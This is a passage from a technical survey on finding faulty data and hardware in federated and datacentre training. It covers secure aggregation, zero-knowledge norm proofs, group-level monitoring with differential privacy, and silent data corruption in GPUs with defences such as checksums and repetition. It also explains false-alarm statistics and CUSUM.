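If C loses its connection before sending, A's and B's numbers add up to 158 instead of 27. The other hospitals hold shares of C's secret key, which let the server recalculate C's masks and remove them. But C might only be slow, and the server could then unmask its late message. Each hospital therefore adds another mask of its own, which the server can remove only if that hospital reported in time. Real updates contain fractions, so clients must first convert them to integers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) does this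 with sums that wrap at 2³², about 4.3 billion.

If the server sees only the sum, it can't measure a single update's norm, test for outliers, score one client on reference data or compare a client's update with its earlier ones. In the first round at the ten monitoring stations, nine send a gradient of −2 and the one with a gain of 1.2 sends −2.4, so the sum is −20.4. Ten honest stations each sending −2.04 would give the same sum. The server can still test the shared model, and clients can still check their own sensors and labels. Outlier tests could in principle run on encrypted updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the general-purpose cryptography required impractical because of its overhead.

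### What a norm proof proves

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that a hidden update has some property without revealing the update. In RoFL, built by Lycklama and colleagues, clients prove that the update's length or its largest entry is within a limit. Such proofs let the server enforce a norm limit again under secure aggregation, though not always exactly. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an approximate proof for the largest entry, in which values below a limit B pass, values above a higher limit B′ almost always fail, and values in between may pass or fail.

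A norm limit stops one client from overwhelming the others. In one of RoFL's tests, a single attacker among 30 clients could plant an error in one round by multiplying its update by 30, and the limit prevented this. Limits helped much less against errors on rare kinds of input. They may also help less against accidental faults that affect such inputs, since few other clients have data that would correct the errors.

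The client proves that ‖u‖ ≤ B, where u is its update, and this statement doesn't involve the data. A hospital that swaps density categories (b) and (c) can send an update of ordinary length with a valid proof. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions a stronger kind of proof, which shows that a client carried out a training step correctly. The hospital could supply this too, because it did carry out the step correctly, but on wrong labels.

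### Finding clients from sums alone

The server can sometimes work out whose data are bad if different clients take part in different rounds. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, score clients by how the shared model does on a test set after each round. When a round improves accuracy more than the round before, its participants gain a point and the previous round's participants lose one. When accuracy falls, that round's participants lose a point.

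The researchers randomised a decreasing share of labels across the clients, from all at the first to none at the last. They tested 12 combinations of dataset, network and number of clients, and ran each ten times for 100 rounds. The scores ranked clients better than chance in all 12, but less accurately when there were more clients. In a separate test, one client reversed its gradients. With 5 clients, its score ended 23 to 27 points below the honest clients' average, but with 100 the gap was only 1 to 6 points. Each client took part in about 40 rounds when there were 5 clients, and about 10 when there were 100.

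A phone that takes part once gets at most a point or two, and so does everyone else in its round. The scores don't help with the seven mammography hospitals either, because all seven took part in every round and would always have equal scores. Pejó and colleagues say the method exploits a privacy leak, and suggest blocking it by hiding who took part or adding noise.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) deliberately gives up some privacy to locate faulty clients. The server forms overlapping groups of clients, gets one secure sum per group, and tests each group's model on a small validation set. The paper's smallest example has five clients, here hospitals A to E, with A, B and D in one group and B, C and E in the other. If only the model from A, B and D does badly, the fault is probably at A or D, because B also belongs to the group that did well. If both models do badly, the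 cause could be B alone or one faulty hospital in each group. Privacy is weaker because the server sees sums over three hospitals instead of five.

On CIFAR-10, with 15 clients and deliberately flipped labels, the method missed few faulty clients and wrongly flagged few honest ones. It suits a small number of organisations that can each send an update several times. Its test treats the best-scoring set of groups as clean, so it misses a fault that affects every group equally.

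### Monitoring by device model, firmware or region

A phone may take part in only one round, but other phones with the same model, firmware version or region take part in many. The server can therefore run a separate secure aggregation for each firmware version and compare the sums, or score each sum on reference data. This lets it track each group across rounds even though it can't track individual phones.

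Grouping works best for shared faults, which outlier tests handle badly. If every phone in a group has the same faulty firmware, the group's average keeps the whole error, but a fault in a single phone gets averaged out.

Groups also differ for reasons other than faults. If old firmware is most common on cheap phones sold in one country, a difference between versions may come from that country's language. The operator should compare versions within the same phone model and region. Giving a new release to a randomly chosen half of the phones first is even better, because the two halves then differ only in firmware and chance.

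### How small a fault a group can reveal

Small groups keep a fault from being diluted, but they need more noise to protect their members. Differential privacy is the standard way to set that noise. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results R,

P(M(d) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ R) + δ

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, adding or removing one person can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The system achieves this by limiting each person's contribution to S and adding noise. For an average over n people, the noise has a standard deviation of zS/n, where a larger z gives more privacy.

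Suppose 10,000 phones run a keyboard app, and each reports the share of suggestions that its user corrected. The share lies between 0 and 1, so S = 1, and it varies between phones with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bad release on 100 phones raises their correction rate by 10 percentage points. The operator compares each group's average with that of an equally large sample from the month before. For a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest visible rise is about

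4.14 · √(0.1²/n + (z/n)²)

The 4.14 is the factor of 2.93 used earlier for reference data, multiplied by √2 because both months' averages are uncertain.

| Phones in the group | Rise in the group's average | Smallest visible rise, z = 1 | Smallest visible rise, z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all) | 0.1 points | 0.42 points | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 (one phone model) | 1 point | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
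| 100 (the bad release) | 10 points | 5.9 points | 42 points |
| 10 (the release in one town) | 10 points | 43 points | None |

With z = 1, the operator detects the fault only by grouping phones by release. Narrowing the group to ten phones adds noise without making the fault any larger. With z = 10, no grouping reveals the fault. An operator might need that much noise because privacy losses add up across reports. If the same phones contribute every time, 100 reports with z = 10 together lose as much privacy as one report with z = 1.

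Lowering S reduces the noise but can also hide the fault. Suppose correction rates normally average 15% but average 25% on the faulty phones, and the system counts any rate above 20% as 20%. For the group of 100 with z = 10, the smallest visible rise falls from 42 points to about 9. But the measured rise also falls, from 10 points to about 5, so the operator still misses the fault.

### Generated examples in place of private data

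An alarm for one release doesn't identify what is wrong with it. In a datacentre, an engineer would look at some of the affected inputs. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, showed how to do something similar when nobody may see the data. They used federated learning with differential privacy to train generative models. These models produce new examples that resemble their training data, and the engineer inspects those examples.

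The first experiment simulated a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Before training, software splits each sentence into words and marks any word outside a 10,000-word vocabulary as out-of-vocabulary. The researchers added a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day to you" began with the single word "Good day". They used posts by about 342,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, and trained each model for 2,000 rounds with 5,000 users per round.

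The word-prediction model can also generate sentences. With the bug, unusually many of these began with an out-of-vocabulary word, which suggested a fault at the start of sentences. A second model was trained to spell out-of-vocabulary words, and only those. Without the bug, its most probable words were programming terms such as "regex", "jsfiddle" and "xcode". When the bug affected 10% of sentences, the top two were "i have" and "i am", and seven of the top ten contained a space. From that list, an engineer would quickly suspect the code that splits sentences into words.

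| Sentences with the bug | Out-of-vocabulary words in the data | Joined words among the 20 most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.52% | 0 |
| 1% | 6.63% | 0 |
| 10% | 7.60% | 9 |
| 100% | 17.89% | 20 |

At 1%, the bug does not show up in the list. The out-of-vocabulary rate rises by 0.11 points, which an operator would notice only if the rate were normally very stable.

The formal privacy guarantee was fairly weak, with ε = 9.22. One user's data could in theory make a result about 10,000 times as likely, although such bounds often overstate the real risk. The figure also covers only one model, and Augenstein and colleagues note that privacy losses add up across all models trained on the same data.

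**Inverted pixels.** The second experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A software update on half the phones swapped black and white before the images reached the classifier. Users had to correct more characters, so the developers would know something was wrong but not what. The data were handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people, each representing one phone user.

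The researchers trained two generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so it trained on the phones while the generator trained on the server. One GAN learned from users whose classification accuracy was above 93.9%, and the other from users below 88.2%. Before the bug, these thresholds marked the best and worst quarters of users. Each GAN trained for 1,000 rounds with ten users per round.

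Only the GAN for low-accuracy users produced images with black and white swapped. After a simulated fix and retraining, neither GAN produced inverted images. Training one GAN on correctly classified images and the other on misclassified ones also revealed the bug.

The fault was severe, and the grouping separated the affected users well. With the bug, 2,125 users fell into the low-accuracy group and 425 into the high-accuracy group. These are exactly the counts expected if all 1,700 affected users moved into the low-accuracy group, where they would make up 80% of users.

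The experiment itself provided almost no privacy. Its noise setting was z = 0.01, which gave an ε of about 10 million. The contribution limit was 0.1, so the noise on the average of ten updates had a standard deviation of

0.01 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.0001

With 1,000 users per round and z = 1, the noise would still be 1 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001, so the images should be at least as clear. For an app with 2 million users, Augenstein and colleagues calculated an ε of 2.38 for the high-accuracy group and 1.48 for the low-accuracy group, but they didn't run training at that scale. The low-accuracy group would have 1.25 million users, each taking part 0.8 times on average, so the method doesn't depend on users returning.

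### Faults that need better generated examples

The generated characters were crude, but an engineer could still see that they were white on black. Labeling generated examples requires more realistic ones, and Augenstein and colleagues say that finding some kinds of bug does too. These would include bugs that slightly blur images or remove fine detail, since a crude generator adds such defects itself. A gain of 1.2 might also be hard to see, but it changes average brightness, which the server can compare between groups without generating anything.

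Label faults are even harder to detect. These GANs generated images without labels, so their output couldn't have revealed that a hospital records category (b) as (c). A model that generated mammograms together with their recorded categories might make this error visible, but only if the generated tissue were accurate enough for a radiologist to grade.

Rare faults can be missed even when they are easy to recognise, because GANs sometimes leave out whole types of example. The researchers did not establish how common a bug must be before a generator reproduces it.

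### What deployed systems offer

Google's systems of 2025 and 2026 can already monitor groups. They process data from phones in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor where even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter a running program. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the program so outsiders can check that the program matches the published code, a process called attestation. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the approach, which Google first used in its Gboard keyboard.

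*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main production use of its system is computing a sum for each group with differential privacy. An operator could list the firmware versions in advance and request an error rate for each. The system can also choose the contribution limit automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of contributions. If a fault affects few phones and makes their values unusually high, the limit cuts those values.

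A language model inside the protected hardware can also read material that no person may see. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes using such a model to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, with ε = 1 for the published counts. According to the paper, the model can also judge the summaries the phone produced, which would give an operator error rates without human labels. But if the model sees only the transcript, it would pass an accurate summary of a transcript garbled by a bad microphone. The transcripts come only from users who agreed to share them, so the results may not hold for everyone.

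This system does not yet use generated data of the kind Augenstein and colleagues proposed. Tandon's June 2026 slides, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, list synthetic data as future work. At that time, the production system ran a small language model on ordinary processors, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs.

Attestation proves which program ran on the server, but not that the phone's data were right. Researchers keep finding ways to extract data from protected hardware through side channels such as timing. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, therefore add secure aggregation inside the protected hardware. Each phone needs to send only one message, and the server never decrypts an individual contribution, even in protected memory. Google plans to use this to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect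 users from unwanted content, works on real phones. According to Gascón and Raykova, such measurements can reveal problems such as drifting models and regional bias, as well as real-world error rates.

Debugging is more limited when even the protected hardware receives only encrypted contributions and their sum. A program that could decrypt each contribution there could also run outlier tests or score individual updates, and release only the results.

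## Detecting wrong arithmetic from faulty processors

Attestation shows which program ran on a processor, but not whether the processor calculated correctly. A defective processor can return a wrong number without signaling an error, which hardware engineers call silent data corruption (SDC). The resulting update can look just like one caused by a bad sensor or wrong labels, but an operator who can repeat the calculation can find the cause much more directly.

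### How one wrong number reaches every copy of the model

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of lasting defect in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. In a stuck-at fault, one point in the circuit always carries a 0 or always carries a 1. In a delay fault, a worn or badly made part passes on its signal slightly late, so the next part may read the wrong value. These errors may occur only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads.

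Memory usually has error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed. They don't help if the processor calculated the wrong value, because memory then stores that value correctly.

The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Many training programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the fraction. An error in the last fraction bit changes a number by less than 1%. But flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 for the lowest bit to 7 for the highest, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. If the highest exponent bit flips in a gradient of 0.01, the result is 0.01 × 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

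In the simplest form of datacentre training, each GPU is a client with its own copy of the model. It computes a gradient on its share of the batch, the GPUs average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy. With 1,000 GPUs, averaging reduces the wrong value to 3.4 × 10³³, but all 1,000 copies receive it. The copies stay identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Most training programs shrink the average gradient when its length exceeds a limit. After an error this large, the wrong entry accounts for nearly all of the length, so shrinking the gradient reduces the other entries to almost nothing. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the length overflows to infinity and the program multiplies every gradient by zero, discarding the work of all the GPUs in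 that step. The weights still move, because the training algorithm continues partly in the direction of earlier steps.

### How often it happens

Google's December 2023 report on its Gemini models estimated that silent data corruption (SDC) from hardware affected training every week or two. In July 2024, Meta reported six unplanned interruptions attributed to SDC during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every nine days. These were 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis in which SDC affected about one machine in 1,000.

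*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a single GPU would have an incident about every 220 years, and a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. ByteDance's rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, while Meta's figures give one per 3.5 million. The difference may be due to how thoroughly each company looked, because most of ByteDance's incidents did not set off the training software's own alarms.

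### Training on faulty servers

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained language models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and gave both the same starting weights and data. The XLA compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy servers agreed to the last bit and any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware. They compared the two servers in each pair after individual blocks of the network, after one training step, and over a whole run.

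When comparing blocks, the researchers overwrote the faulty node's results with the healthy node's after each block so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in this test. On Node 11, the worst, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong, compared with 0.5% on Node 10 and less than one in 60,000 on each of the others. But the errors could be huge. At worst, Node 9's wrong attention values were off by an average of 119 times the correct value.

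To measure the effect on one step, the researchers let errors spread through the step and then reset the weights. With g as the correct gradient and g′ as the faulty node's, they calculated the noise-to-signal ratio at the worst step j:

maxⱼ ‖g′ⱼ − gⱼ‖ / ‖gⱼ‖

The highest ratio was 0.051, on Node 11, and the lowest was about 10⁻¹⁵. For comparison, the monitoring station with a gain of 1.2 has a ratio of 0.2 in the first round. A test that compares clients' updates would be unlikely to detect a change of 5% or less.

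When Ma and colleagues stopped resetting the weights, the faulty nodes' models drifted steadily away from the healthy ones over 2,500 steps of pretraining (training from scratch on general text), but their training losses remained nearly identical. The data were sound, unlike those of a hospital whose validation labels share the errors in its training labels, yet the loss still did not reveal the arithmetic errors.

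Node 13 made no errors until step 450. Its weights then diverged about as fast as those of nodes with far more errors. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly starts the divergence, which training then amplifies. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of the harm errors do.

Faulty nodes did real harm in some runs when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy node's model scored 90.8%. Changing only the random seed altered 6.7% of its answers, and most faulty nodes altered no more than that. But the loss spiked on three nodes. Two of the models recovered before training ended, while Node 6's spike came near the end and left a model that got every test question wrong. On another set, OpenbookQA, the loss didn't spike on any node. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data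 Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, likewise found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

These experiments may overstate the harm to a large job, because each model trained entirely on one faulty node, while a large job would spread the work across thousands of nodes. They probably understate how often the hardware makes errors, since frequent checks slow the chips and some defects appear only under heavy load. For example, Node 14 rarely made errors when the researchers checked every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they checked less often.

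### Permanent faults behind a normal loss

Tyagi and colleagues studied many more cases by simulating defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU. They recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output and reproduced such patterns while training two small GPT-2 language models. Each of the 7,664 runs used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 28.54 without faults.

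The results for the smaller model depended on the number format. FP16 is another 16-bit format, and FP8 uses only eight bits.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because, among the models that did not crash, those using FP8 varied least. But FP8 models also crashed most often. An operator worried about silent faults might still prefer FP8, since a crash is visible.

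Errors in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. When the fault was active at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was still 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of 192 or more.

The loss curves took four forms. In some runs the loss spiked and recovered, and in others repeated spikes ended in lasting damage. Some runs had no spikes, but their loss settled too high. In the rest, the loss followed the normal curve while the weights drifted. Drifted versions of the larger model did worse than fault-free ones on two language tests, although some of that gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

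A common safeguard skips any training step whose loss is infinite or "not a number". It let training recover in many cases where it would have crashed, but it doesn't detect wrong values that are finite.

The location of the fault mattered more than this safeguard. Errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed back between layers, often caused crashes. Tyagi and colleagues give averaging as one reason, because it divides an error in one GPU's weight gradients by the number of GPUs. Averaging also dilutes the effects of the other errors, so it can't fully explain the difference. A wrong layer output probably does more harm because it affects the gradients of many weights at once.

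### Which faults persist

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared temporary errors in different parts of two small language models. At 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values, then measured the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end.

Errors in the calculations that control attention had the most lasting effect. For each word, a language model compares a list of numbers called a query with the keys of other words to set how much weight each one gets. It then mixes the words' values in those proportions. Errors in the values, or in the layers after attention, caused the largest immediate rises in loss, but these faded as training continued. The largest rise at the end of training came from errors in queries and keys, which had barely changed the loss at first.

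This is probably because the model converts its comparisons into proportions between 0 and 1. A wildly wrong query can't produce a very large output, but it can make the model use the wrong words and learn from them. An alarm based on sudden rises in loss would mostly catch the errors that fade anyway.

### Tests with known answers

A datacentre can test each server by running a short, fixed training job and comparing the result with stored correct values. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study includes such a job in the tests it runs when it installs a server and when customers return it.

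A fault may not appear during a test. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If each run has a one in 50 chance of an error, you need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the same formula as for relabelling. The fault also appeared only when the numbers in the calculation fell within certain ranges, so a test with other numbers could miss it every time.

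*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Lei and colleagues report that hardware diagnostic suites find about 70% of them but take over eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. The two papers probably refer to different tests. Testing new hardware isn't enough, because only 25% of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

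### Repeating the computation

Running every calculation on two machines and comparing the results would catch nearly all processor errors, but it doubles the computation. Ma and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which a spare "shadow" copy of the model repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 1,000 copies, this adds 0.1% more computation. But if one copy makes errors in 1% of its steps, the spare would take 100,000 steps on average to check that copy during a step with an error.

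To save memory, some training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass (which calculates the model's predictions) and recalculate them during the backward pass (which calculates the gradients). *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the second calculation to check the first. According to Xia and colleagues, SpareTrain also duplicates the rest of the computation, and limits the overhead by using time when GPUs would otherwise be idle.

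ByteDance also uses repetition to find the faulty GPU after a suspicious event. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same batch and compares their results at a few points, which slows training by 3%. When the results differ, it repeats the step in more detail to locate the GPU. SDCHunter has helped resolve 40 incidents.

When a computation is repeated to check for errors, the second run should use different hardware. Repeating it on the same GPU is less reliable because a GPU that always errs could give the same wrong answer twice. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, defective GPUs replayed the workloads that had exposed them, and their error rates ranged from every replay to one in 100 million.

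### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which a program can check without repeating it. Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, written here with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The program can get these sums another way, by adding up the rows of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying by A:

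1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If the GPU returns 26 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41, so the check fails. In a similar check on the columns, the sums should be 62 and 72 but are 62 and 76. The error is therefore in the first row and second column, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, while the row check takes only about n². For n = 4,096, the check needs about 1/4,096 as many multiplications. It adds a larger fraction than that to the running time because the program also has to move the numbers in and out of memory.

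Rounding makes the check less useful. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, so an error of 4 is only one rounding step. The program must allow for ordinary rounding. The standard allowance assumes that the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's rounding unit, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms, this product is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16.

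Ma and colleagues tried the check on their faulty nodes. In bfloat16 it raised false alarms on healthy nodes, and in 32-bit arithmetic it regularly found errors on only one of the 15 faulty nodes. They suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the allowance or occurred outside matrix multiplication. The check's extra work may also have reduced the load on the chips and made errors rarer.

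Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, combines checksums with repetition. The matrix units in modern GPUs add up products at higher precision than they store the results, and AEGIS uses this extra precision to distinguish faults from rounding. It repeats suspicious calculations while a GPU would otherwise be idle, then compares the two results bit by bit. AEGIS found the 18 ByteDance incidents and slowed training by 0.86%. Other checks later found only one incident that it had missed, though that count excludes errors that no check detected.

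### Monitoring the size of updates

Altenbernd and colleagues look for harmful changes to the weights instead of wrong arithmetic. Their detector calculates the root-mean-square change in each group of weights at step t and calls the largest Rₜ. It raises an alarm when

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here μ is the average difference between successive values of R early in training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step. With the recommended α of 0.05, the threshold is 10μ when the length rises by 4, and 2μ when it rises by 100. If the length doesn't rise, only an infinite or "not a number" gradient can set off the alarm.

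After an alarm, the program repeats the step from the same weights and data. A healthy step gives the same value of R, while a corrupted one most likely gives a different one.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested detection and repetition on a single GPU by flipping exponent bits during matrix multiplication, starting a fault about once every 100 steps. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the faults raised the loss after 10,000 steps from 3.26 to 3.34. With detection and repetition, the loss was 3.26, and each step took 11.68 seconds instead of 11.61. However, they turned off the faults during each repeat, so the second result was always correct.

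### Comparing the defences

Xia and colleagues tested several defences against the same faults, including their own, TrainSDC. It calculates queries and keys twice and compares how much each GPU's layers enlarge their signals. It also multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before calculating gradients, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. This scaling temporarily turns a gradient of 0.01 into about 328, which already has its highest exponent bit set to 1, so flipping that bit shrinks the number instead of enlarging it.

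The table shows results for a Llama model with about a billion weights when each fault produces 10 or 100,000 wrong values. ATTNChecker uses checksums to protect attention.

| Defence | Extra time | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong values | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Check for infinite or "not a number" values | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
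| ATTNChecker | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The update detector did better against the larger faults, probably because it detected more of them. Its overhead was also far higher here than in its original paper, possibly because Altenbernd and colleagues' steps were long, up to 11.6 seconds, so a fixed overhead was a smaller share of each step.

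TrainSDC did best, but its developers designed the test around temporary errors and turned off the faults when repeating a step. On a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, TrainSDC took 6.76% more time. Its check on signal growth, tested alone on the Llama model, caught 41 of 48 large faults but only 17 of 48 small ones. The check raised no false alarms in 200 fault-free steps, but even if its true false-alarm rate were 0.5% per step, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would include about 500 unnecessary repeats.

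| Approach | Cost | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Time out of service, over eight hours to find one faulty GPU | The whole machine, before or between jobs | Faults that need other inputs or conditions, or start later |
| Full duplication on a second machine | About 100% | Every calculation | A fault that both machines share |
| Shadow copy | 0.1% with 1,000 copies | One copy per step | Errors in all the other copies |
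| Checksums with repetition (AEGIS) | 0.86% | Matrix products, attention and work that training already repeats | Errors elsewhere, or too small to stand out from rounding |
| Size of updates | About 1% in one study, 11–12% in another | The combined effect of a step | Small errors |

### Why repetition doesn't expose bad data

Suppose the shared weight in the monitoring example is 2. The station with a gain of 1.2 sends a gradient of 0.48, when the correct value is 0. Another station has an accurate sensor, but its processor makes an error and also returns 0.48, so the server receives the same update from both.

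When a healthy machine repeats the two calculations, the second station's gradient changes to 0, which reveals the bad processor. The first station's gradient is still 0.48 because the healthy machine correctly applies the same formula to the same wrong readings. Repeating the calculations would also fail to detect a bug in the training code if the healthy machine ran the same code.

The repeat needs the same starting weights, examples and random seed, and ideally the same order of operations. With numbers rounded to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Two healthy GPUs of different makes may add numbers in different orders and so disagree slightly. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

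An engineer in a datacentre can repeat any training step whose inputs are still available. In federated training, only the client holds the data, so a hospital would have to repeat the step itself, and a phone may already have deleted the examples.

*Silent data corruption*, a set of engineering notes, recommends rerunning training from a saved copy of the model after a suspicious event to see whether the problem comes back. One normal rerun doesn't show that the hardware is sound. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same saved copy, at least six of which had loss spikes at different steps. A bad batch would cause trouble at the same step each time if the order of examples stayed the same. The operator needs a copy from before the fault, because every rerun inherits any damage already in the saved model.

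A faulty processor can also corrupt training data. If it miscalculates while converting mammograms for training and the hospital saves the results, every later training step uses the same wrong images. Repeating a step on a working machine then gives the same update, and the hospital can find the error only by converting the original files again.

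## Setting alarms and repairing the shared model

Most of these checks produce a score, and an operator has to decide how high a score warrants action. In a long training run, even a threshold that seems strict can trigger more alarms than the staff can investigate.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose a server checks 200 clients in each of 500 rounds, and the check wrongly flags a healthy client 1% of the time. The 100,000 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or two per round. A healthy client's chance of avoiding a false alarm in all 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the check would wrongly flag nearly every healthy client at least once.

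True alarms are much rarer. If a fraction π of updates is faulty, and the check flags a share s of the faulty updates and a share f of the healthy ones, the share of alarms that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If two clients each send 50 bad updates before someone repairs the fault, π is 0.001. If the check catches 90% of those updates, the operator gets 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8% of the alarms are true.

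A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are true but misses more faults. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 10 false alarms and makes 82% of alarms true, but the check catches only 46% of the same bad updates. The check at this threshold is nearly useless for a mild fault. A client whose score rises by one standard deviation has an 85% chance of sending all 50 bad updates without an alarm.

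One statistical method for monitoring many clients at once limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms so far. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that the threshold rises as monitoring continues, so a fault that begins late can take a very long time to detect. The alternative is to set a false-alarm rate for each client, which roughly fixes the total number of false alarms in a given period. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines a related measure, the expected time until a chosen number of false alarms has occurred. This measure may suit an operator who knows how many alarms the staff can investigate each week.

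### Adding up weak evidence

A mild fault leaves a little evidence in every round, and the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds it up. Let x be a client's score in one round, such as how much its update raises the loss on reference images of category (d), minus the other clients' median. The server converts this to

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the client's score while it was healthy. It then starts with S = 0 and calculates after each round

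S = max(0, S + z − k)

An alarm sounds when S exceeds h. While the client is healthy, z averages zero, so subtracting k each round tends to lower S. S cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay detection of a later fault. If a fault raises the average z to 1, S grows by about 1 − k per round. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, S reaches the threshold after about ten rounds.

The best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. For normally distributed scores, the ratio of a score z's likelihood after a shift of δ to its likelihood without one has logarithm δ(z − δ/2). With k = δ/2, the test therefore adds up these logarithms, each divided by δ. For δ = 1, an S of 5 means that the scores since S was last zero are e⁵, or about 148, times as likely with the fault as without it.

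The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this test with one that checks each score separately and raises an alarm beyond three standard deviations. The figures are the average number of rounds until an alarm.

| Steady shift, in standard deviations | Single-score test | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
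| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the single-score test and gives fewer false alarms. The single-score test is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many operators run both.

The chapter also includes an example with 15 simulated readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading goes beyond three standard deviations. S reaches 4.98 at the eleventh reading and 5.91 at the twelfth, so the alarm sounds at the twelfth, five readings after the change.

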